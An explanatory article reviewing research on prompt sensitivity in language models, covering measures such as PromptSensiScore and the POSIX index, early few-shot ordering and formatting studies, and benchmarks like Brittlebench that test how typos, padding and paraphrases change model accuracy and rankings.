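# Prompt sensitivity in language models and whether fine-tuning can remove it

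## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to answer differently when the wording or layout of a request changes but its meaning does not. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the question. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sort questions by what each one was about, such as a person, a number or an entity. When they added a grammatical article to the short description of the "entity" class, GPT-3.5 gave the same question a different label. A programmer could encounter this problem without noticing, because software libraries often assemble the prompt automatically from labels and descriptions in the code.

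Adding or removing "the" in a classification prompt doesn't make it a new request, but it can change the label the model returns. The reason for the change is hard to identify. The model may have no stable grasp of the task, two labels may have been nearly tied before the edit, or the class description may have been too vague to determine the answer. Further training might fix some of these problems and not others, so it matters which one an experiment has measured.

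### From text to answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Along the way, each layer of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. The final hidden state yields a raw score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

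$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps, and researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log probability, which turns the product into a sum:

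$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every term depends on $x$, the exact text. "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" are different token sequences, so different numbers enter the network. No step converts texts with the same meaning into the same input. If two paraphrases get the same answer, it is because training happened to make the network treat them alike.

A prompt's format can also be detected in the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, collected LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden states for prompts in ten formats and trained a classifier to identify the format from them. Using only the 100 directions along which the states varied most, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. This shows that the network doesn't discard formatting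 early on. It doesn't prove that the model represented the task differently in each format, since a hidden state can encode the format alongside a good representation of the task.

Experimenters usually build prompts from a template, a fixed wording and layout with slots for the individual questions, such as "Input: … Sentiment: …". A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. Neither changes the model's weights.

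Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training an existing model on pairs of inputs $x$ and desired outputs $y$, adjusting its weights to lower $-\log P(y \mid x)$ on those pairs. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model learns to follow instructions in general. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) formalizes the simplest version, in which each dataset has a single template. Training then raises the probability of the desired response to that template, but the loss has no term for other ways of asking.

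Many fine-tuning experiments train only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a square layer of width 4,096 and a rank of 8, the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The correction can change the layer's output along only eight directions, so full fine-tuning might still remove an effect that an adapter fails to remove.

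### Why an answer can change

The most ordinary explanation for a changed answer is chance. At any temperature above zero, the software samples the next token according to its probability, so two identical requests can get different answers. Hosted models still vary at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and computers round differently depending on the order. The effect on probabilities is tiny near 0 or 1 and matters most between about 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). One would also expect a change of wording to tip the answer in that middle range, so an experiment that never repeats the identical prompt can easily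 mistake noise for sensitivity.

Strictly, only changes that preserve a prompt's meaning count as tests of prompt sensitivity. These include typos, new layouts, paraphrases and reordering the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) made 60 variants of every prompt: 20 with typos, 20 with new layouts and 20 paraphrases. They made the typos by inserting, dropping, swapping or mistyping letters in one, two, four or eight tokens. They wrote the layout templates themselves and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate the paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 on their sensitivity index for new templates, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for typos. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. A study that tests only one kind of change therefore supports conclusions about that kind only.

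It is hard to vary a prompt without changing its meaning. Sclar and colleagues were the strictest, using a formal grammar that varies separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options but leaves the words unchanged. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were less strict in *ProSA*. Their twelve templates for each dataset include some that assign the model a role, some that add emotional encouragement and some that impose requirements on the output. An instruction about the form of the output is arguably a different request, so a model should respond to it. For open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 models rewrite the prompts, corrected the results by hand, and asked annotators whether the two versions meant the same. The annotators agreed for 88% to 92% of pairs, so roughly one rewrite in ten had changed the meaning even after correction, and a different answer to one of those is not an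 error.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical models, rightly treats sensitivity as a defect only when the model's answer should have stayed the same.

Mistaking missing information for prompt sensitivity has probably inflated reported figures more than any other confusion. Errica and colleagues found an example while debugging their own prompts. They had Meta's Llama 3 classify questions under 30 rewordings of the task description and listed the ten questions with the least stable labels. All ten concerned dates ("When was the telephone invented?"), and the prompt had never said that the dataset classes dates as "number", which is not obvious. After they added a sentence saying so, correct labels across the ten questions rose from 152 out of 300 to 259, even though the wording still varied as much as before.

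Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more widely in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They compared minimal prompts, like those in the original GPT-3 experiments, with prompts that state the task and the allowed answers, using ten wordings of each on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice sets, accuracy varied across wordings by 20–30% with minimal prompts and by 2–3% with clear instructions. Average accuracy rose by only about 3%, so the instructions mainly reduced the variation between wordings.

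They also explain why the minimal prompts fail. Many experiments take the model's answer to be whichever label word ("positive" or "negative") is more probable as the next token, instead of letting it write one. If the prompt never asks for a label, both probabilities can be tiny, and the difference between them is then little more than noise. Clear instructions didn't fully solve the problem. On AG News, a news-classification dataset, they lowered accuracy for every model, and the most reliable fix combined them with solved examples and an instruction-tuned model.

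### Measuring it

Take ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and two templates that mean the same.

| Questions | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | wrong |
| 3–8 | right | right |
| 9–10 | wrong | right |
| Score | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The average is the same, yet four of the ten answers flipped. Whether this model counts as robust depends entirely on the measure.

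The oldest measure is best-to-worst spread. If $m(p_k)$ is the model's accuracy under prompt format $p_k$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_k m(p_k) - \min_k m(p_k)$$

In the example the spread is zero. Another weakness is that the spread can grow but never shrink as more formats are tried. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so a reported spread means little without the number of formats tested. It is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how badly an unlucky choice of format could turn out.

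Standard deviation across wordings uses all the scores rather than only the highest and lowest. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) adopts it because a single unusual prompt can dominate the spread. In the example, the standard deviation is also zero because it too is calculated from averages. *ReJump* (2025) refines the measure by dividing the standard deviation across wordings by the standard deviation across random seeds with the wording fixed. A ratio near 1 means rewording moves the result no more than chance does.

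To register the four flips, a measure has to compare answers question by question. PromptSensiScore (PSS), from Zhuo and colleagues, does this. For each question it takes every pair of prompts and averages the difference in correctness, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

PSS is the mean of $S$ over all questions. In the example, $S$ is 1 for four questions and 0 for six, so PSS is 0.4. Zhuo and colleagues call a model robust when its PSS is below 0.1, so this is far above their threshold. With twelve prompts, one wrong answer to a question makes 11 of the 66 pairs differ, so $S$ is 0.17. Three wrong answers make 27 pairs differ, so $S$ is 0.41. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) uses a simpler flip rate, which compares each answer with the answer to one reference prompt.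 This rate tracked PSS closely in a check on 50 examples.

The question-by-question view also matters in real data. In four models that Sadrieh tested, a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variability per example came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that a template's effect depended on the example. Searching for the best overall template would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

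PSS has a gap of its own. A model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording scores a perfect 0, because correctness never changes. The sensitivity measure of Errica and colleagues avoids this by ignoring correctness altogether. It averages the model's label probabilities over $Q$ rewordings of the prompt,

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i),$$

and takes the entropy of the result, divided by its maximum for $C$ classes:

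$$S_\tau(x) = -\frac{\sum_y p_\tau(y \mid x)\,\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)}{\ln C}$$

A score of 0 means the model gives the same label every time, and 1 means its labels are spread evenly over all classes. In the example, each flipped question splits evenly between two of four options, which gives $\ln 2/\ln 4 = 0.5$, and the average over ten questions is 0.2. The measure doesn't require correct answers, so it is easy to run on new data. However, a model that chooses among all labels with equal probability under every wording would also score 1, even though the wording has no effect. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running the model at temperature zero, so that each wording produces a single label.

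Their companion measure, consistency, compares two questions $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

$$C_y(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|p_\tau(c \mid x) - p_\tau(c \mid x')\right|$$

If the model labels one question "person" under all 30 rewordings, and another "person" under 15 and "entity" under 15, the two questions have a consistency of 0.5. When sensitivity is high, high consistency means the rewordings cause the same mistakes across the whole class, and a better prompt may fix them together. Low consistency suggests the problem is in the model. Both measures need to be read alongside accuracy, because a program that always outputs the same label has zero sensitivity and perfect consistency.

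The POSIX index, from Chatterjee and colleagues, works with log probabilities, so it also picks up changes too small to alter the answer. Given $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the same intent and the model's responses $y_i$, it asks how much less (or more) probable each response becomes under each of the other prompts:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}$$

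Here $d_{ij}$ is the change in the log probability of response $y_j$ when prompt $x_i$ replaces the prompt that produced it, and $\psi$ is the average change over all such swaps. Dividing by $L_j$, the length of the response in tokens, lets the index handle open-ended text. The index for a dataset is the average of $\psi$. It tends to rise with the number of distinct responses, how evenly they are split, how much they differ in meaning, and how much the model's confidence in the same response varies. Suppose two prompts both get the one-token answer "B", with probability 0.90 under one and 0.45 under the other. Every measure based only on the answers gives zero, but $\psi$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

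Whether a halved probability counts as sensitivity when the answer stays the same depends on what one wants to know. It makes no difference to a user who reads only the answer, but it is evidence that the model does not fully represent the two prompts as the same request. Measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts.

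### Early findings, 2021 to 2023

The results that made prompt sensitivity well known come from models now several generations old. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four solved examples of film-review classification and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%.

They found three biases behind this. The model favoured labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in its training data. With three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. Together, the biases often simply shifted the model's probabilities. For one prompt, moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model's probabilities did separate good reviews from bad ones, but the default cut-off was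 in the wrong place.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by putting "N/A" where the review should go. In one case the model rated this empty input 61.8% positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability on the empty input corrects for the shift. A review rated 60% positive is then classified as negative, since 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points without any training.

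Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and saw a similar range. Good orders did not carry over between models. One that gave the largest GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy gave the next size down 51.6%. Calibration raised accuracy but left a lot of variance. They concluded that order sensitivity was probably a fundamental issue for learning from examples in the prompt, largely because adding more examples to GPT-2's prompts did not remove it. Their GPT-3 results give some reason to doubt this. On film reviews, the standard deviation across orders fell from 10.7 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter model to 0.6 in the 175-billion one, but the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective from objective sentences.

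In 2023, Sclar and colleagues kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the formatting. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. On a task with four types of stereotype to choose from, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so not knowing the answer can't explain the 4.3%. The most likely explanation seems to be a strong bias towards the wrong labels, of the kind Zhao and colleagues described.

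A wider search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 56.2 on GPT-3.5. The medians were much lower, at 17.1 and 6.4 points, and better reflect what a typical user of those models would have seen.

Sclar and colleagues also found very little pattern in which formats work. When they changed a format in two small steps, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would happen if the three scores were in random order. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which undermines comparisons between models. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least two points. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who had tried only one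 format would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

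## Benchmark experiments that reword the same question

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of their prompts and tested models from 2023 or earlier. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) at Meta ran a much broader test on later models. They took eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and asked the same questions again with up to fifteen kinds of change.

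Six kinds of change alter the words or spacing within the text: typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words, split words, extra spaces around punctuation, and runs of up to ten spaces in the middle of the text. Three pad the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. Three add a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. The last three are paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which replaced words, rearranged the grammar or rewrote the question freely.

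A change counts as meaning-preserving here if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. To check the four riskiest kinds of change (typos, deletions, merged words and split words), the team had GPT-5 judge 2,400 altered questions, and all but five (99.8%) passed. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures involved words or symbols that carry the logic of a question, such as a split that broke up "greater than". Human annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

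This standard considers only whether a question can be answered, so a question can meet it and still be hard to read. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than even a careless typist would produce. A model that loses only a few points on such text is performing fairly well.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points it lost under four of the changes, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A negative number means accuracy rose.

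| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
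| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.49 points when the words were damaged and up to 0.38 when they were paraphrased. GPT-5 lost up to 9.32 and 5.66 points, respectively. Each figure is the largest loss among several changes (six kinds of damage, three paraphrases), which slightly exaggerates the contrast between damage and paraphrase. Claude's 6.49-point loss came from the runs of spaces, while typos alone lowered its score by 4.28 points.

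Every model except GPT-5 handled paraphrases with almost no loss. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, so rewording by ordinary users could do more harm. There is some sign of this in older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models on medical exam questions. The models mostly tolerated synonyms but often failed when the sentences were restructured.

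GPT-5's results look odd. It scored lower on the original questions than Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model. It also lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under ten different changes, including a persona (4.0 points, compared with 1.0 for Claude) and spaces around punctuation (3.7, compared with 0.2). Such similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause other than the wording, perhaps in how the software ran the model or read its answers. The paraphrase loss also varied widely across benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. This one result is not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is unusually sensitive to paraphrase.

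Padding the prompt with extra characters produced the study's headline figure, a fall of about 21%. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the quotation marks lowered the same model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below random guessing. Forgetting facts could hardly push accuracy below chance, so the model was probably failing to give answers in the expected form. Padding barely changed the accuracy of the two commercial models, and Claude gained 1.5 points from extra spaces.

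Models can also copy damaged text from the prompt into their output. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changes to the prompt's words cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied split-up variable names into their programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5, while added material such as a persona raised the Llama model's score by 11.8 points.

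Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used typos much more sparingly, altering one spot in 10% of the words. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% on the original text, 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos, and 56.9% with swapped letters. With fillers such as "um" added instead, it scored 84.0%. They attribute the difference to tokenization, since a typo breaks a familiar word into fragments the model has rarely seen, while a filler adds familiar tokens.

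Part of the drop in accuracy from swaps occurs because some swaps change the problem and its correct answer, which isn't prompt sensitivity. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84. When a swap changed a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Brittlebench avoids this problem by keeping typos out of equations and other mathematical expressions.

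The same study tested GPT-5.4, released in 2026. With reasoning switched off, the model's average score fell 9.3 points, from 90.8% to 81.5%, when the questions had neighbouring-key typos. GPT-5 lost as much in Brittlebench with typos in about half the words, though the two studies used different benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, so the 9.3-point figure is uncertain by several points, but a strong recent model clearly did worse on text that any reader could follow.

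Correcting the text first did not reliably help. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss in the best of four conditions and worsened the results in two. When the model was asked to correct the prompts itself, its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

### Changes in rankings

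Sclar and colleagues had found that a change of format could reverse the ranking of two models. Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open-weight models, but not the two commercial ones, on each task before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

The figure counts any change in the ranking, including a swap of two neighbours, and some neighbours were already less than two points apart. Rank correlations measure how much the order changed, with 1 meaning an identical ranking. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94. Without solved examples, most prompt changes gave average correlations of 0.80 to 0.91, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Wording therefore rarely reversed the ranking, but it could easily decide which of two similar models ranked higher.

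### Splitting the variance

Whether a model answers correctly varies with the difficulty of the question and with how that question is worded. Brittlebench uses the law of total variance to separate these two sources of variation.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\bar Y_i$ be its average on item $i$ over all wordings, and $\bar Y$ its average over everything. Each outcome's distance from the overall average has two parts:

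$$Y_{ij} - \bar Y = (Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i) + (\bar Y_i - \bar Y)$$

Now square both sides and average over all items and wordings. The cross term $2(Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i)(\bar Y_i - \bar Y)$ vanishes, because within one item the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero. A variable that is always 0 or 1 and has mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$, so for $I$ items the result is

$$\underbrace{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i (\bar Y_i - \bar Y)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i \bar Y_i(1-\bar Y_i)}_{\text{prompt effects}}$$

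The brittleness score is the prompt term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers two items, each worded two ways. It gets the first item right both times (1, 1) and the second right only once (1, 0). The item averages are 1 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.75.

- The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- Item difficulty contributes (0.25² + 0.25²)/2 = 0.0625.
- Prompt effects contribute (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125.

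Prompt effects therefore make up two thirds of the variance, although only one of the four answers was wrong.

The score is easy to misread because it measures prompt effects as a share of total variance, which also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If a model answers ten items under two wordings and one item flips between right and wrong, prompt effects account for 53% of the variance when the other nine are always right, but only 10% when five are always right and four are always wrong. A model that gets nearly everything right can therefore have a high brittleness score with very few flips.

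Prompt effects accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Their share was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions, and lower on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares to saturation, since models that already know similar amounts differ mainly in how they handle surface features of the text.

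The full derivation has a third term, for variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt. The team ran each prompt only once, so the prompt term includes any such variation and is an upper bound. Like PSS, the score misses changes from one wrong answer to another. It also depends on the chosen edits, and harsher typos would raise it for any model.

### Stable averages and changing answers

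Different prompts can give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions, which Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. Many benchmark designers have concluded that wording doesn't matter because the average held steady across a few paraphrases, and prompt multiplicity shows how that conclusion can be wrong. The paper examines 16 models, mostly older open ones, on eight benchmarks of factual questions. Its main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two of the tested prompts produce different answers.

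On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, accuracy varied by less than half a percent across prompts, but the answers to more than half the questions changed. GPT-NeoX 20B, for example, scored about 29% with every prompt but had an ambiguity of 52%. As in the earlier ten-question example, gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as one would expect from a model that is guessing.

Models scored similarly low on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but ambiguity was only about 20% because they mostly repeated the same false answers under every prompt. Rewording a question can expose a guess but not a misconception the model always repeats, so the two kinds of error need different remedies. Only 15–20% of answers on the two benchmarks were both correct and stable, which is below the reported accuracy. As with best-to-worst spread, adding prompts can increase ambiguity but cannot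 reduce it.

More capable models show the same pattern on problems with an exact answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses pairs of puzzles about people standing in a line. Each premise places two neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob"), and the question asks whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. The second puzzle in each pair reverses the wording of some premises ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the names and premises, without changing the correct answer. The lines range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs at each length.

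GPT-5-mini averaged 70% on the original puzzles and 72% on the rewritten ones, but it got exactly one of the two versions right in 33% of pairs. It went from right to wrong 278 times and from wrong to right 314 times. GPT-4.1 performed well on lines of up to 128 people. On the longest lines, it got 77.5% of the original puzzles right but solved both versions in only 56.8% of pairs.

Shuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Reversing all the premises as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Wording also affected accuracy when the structure stayed the same. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5 27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right puzzles, although "yes" was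 correct for only half. This resembles the label biases that Zhao and colleagues described in GPT-3, so a good part of the loss may again come from a shifted threshold for answering "yes".

These failures are less clearly failures of logic. The person at the front never stands behind anyone, so a solver can skip the chain and look for a single premise that mentions the person in question. In a text with a thousand premises, the hard part may be finding that premise.

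### Requests without a single correct answer

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers have to compare scores or choices. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, to invent alien creatures. Three other models counted how many of ten features, such as locomotion and body plan, departed from life on Earth. Average scores ranged from 3.28 to 6.55. Scores changed when the prompt was paraphrased, so the benchmark averages them over six prompts.

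The six prompts set different tasks rather than rewording the same one. For instance, one specifies a planet without light, and another asks for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth. No model came first under all six, but this can't be attributed to wording alone.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a null result. Its questions describe a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged, such as a dog standing in shallow water and an e-book reader that has just fallen in. The models assessed both risks, then chose which to deal with first. Before the choice, the researchers replaced the model's risk assessments with a paraphrase or with a version that no longer indicated which risk was greater. They did not change the decision question.

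Qwen3.5 27B chose the object in 39.8% of cases with its original assessments and 38.8% with the paraphrase. This is weak evidence of invariance on its own, because removing the content had no clear effect either. The other model, dots3-note-prev, chose the object in 97.1% of cases with its original assessments, 91.4% with the paraphrase, and 81.5% with the content removed. For this model, rewording had more than a third of the effect of removing the content.

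A second experiment makes a better case for invariance, because the content clearly influenced the models' decisions and the wording had less effect. The researchers edited sentences in the models' reasoning that put living beings before property. Neutralising such a sentence lowered the choice of the person or animal by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models, and paraphrasing it did not produce the same drop. These are averages, so individual choices could still have flipped in both directions.

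*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of reworded requests. The researchers took 12,000 instructions for tasks including coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. The higher an instruction's average score, the less its scores varied across wordings, and the relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.70$). The researchers call this a scaling law of stability, but it does not involve model size.

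Much of the correlation may be arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 95 and one scores 30, the low score reduces the average to 89 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 19. Because the scale stops at 100, an instruction can only have a very high average if nearly all its versions score well. Some versions also changed the request, since one of the five rewriting strategies was to introduce ambiguity and another was to add irrelevant background.

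They also found that robust instructions tended to contain specialised terms ("validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs") and explicit directions about what to produce. An automatic rewriter that added both reduced the variance on coding tasks by 40.7% without lowering average quality. This is consistent with Pecher and colleagues' finding that clear instructions help in classification.

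### The newest models

The best evidence on models released since mid-2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. A variant might rename people, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. More than half the families involve images. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

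They drew six responses to every prompt. If $c$ of the six are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A family's score is the product of this number over its four prompts, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 correct responses out of 16. A single wrong response among a family's 24 reduces its score to 5/15, or one third.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under the stricter standard, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

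Repetition hardly affected GPT-6.2 Astra's score, which was 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when four tries at the same prompt all had to succeed. Nearly all of its fall to 92.4% came from requiring success on all four differently worded prompts in a family. Among the top twelve models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every try.

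Two features of the benchmark make it harder to attribute this to prompt sensitivity. First, the variants keep the logic of the original question but not necessarily its answer, so they are closer to related questions than to paraphrases. Second, different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. If each model were sensitive to different wording, the failures would be more scattered, so some variants are probably harder than others.

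The designers also kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes failures more common than they would be on ordinary questions. The 86% fairly measures reliability on such families, but the remaining 14% is not the share of questions that a paraphrase can break.

Some errors were the opposite of prompt sensitivity. In 8% of wrong responses, the model missed a changed detail in the question and either gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle or accepted a false premise. A model trained to treat similar wordings alike could make this mistake more often.

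### Scale and reasoning

Larger models are usually less sensitive, but the benefit depends on how the prompt is changed. In Brittlebench, typos lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 9.3 points and still lowered that of the 32-billion model by 7.5. Quotation marks lowered the 8-billion model's score far more than the 4-billion model's. Training also matters. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3 points when given a persona, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, lost 1.0.

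Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only about a point, but swapped letters lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points. Model size made a larger difference in the logic puzzles, where Qwen3.5 9B solved both versions in 33% of pairs and the 27-billion-parameter model did so in 63%. GPT-5-mini solved both in 55% of pairs and GPT-5 in 84%.

The newest models continue the trend unevenly. On Humanity's First Exam, the small model GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6% on the 16-out-of-16 measure, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable improved from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

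Reasoning before answering has helped greatly in some experiments and apparently done harm in others. The clearest gain is in the logic puzzles. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs. This rose to 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort, and accuracy rose similarly. On puzzles with lines of 2,048 people, which also used a different mix of presentations, GPT-5.4 at high effort still got 94% of the original puzzles right but only 65% of the rewritten ones. Its two answers agreed in 67% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

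Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces, and found that written reasoning only slightly reduced the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The 0.41-point difference is statistically significant because the sample was large, but few users would notice it. These scores exclude questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer, which may be one reason the losses are smaller than in the main results.

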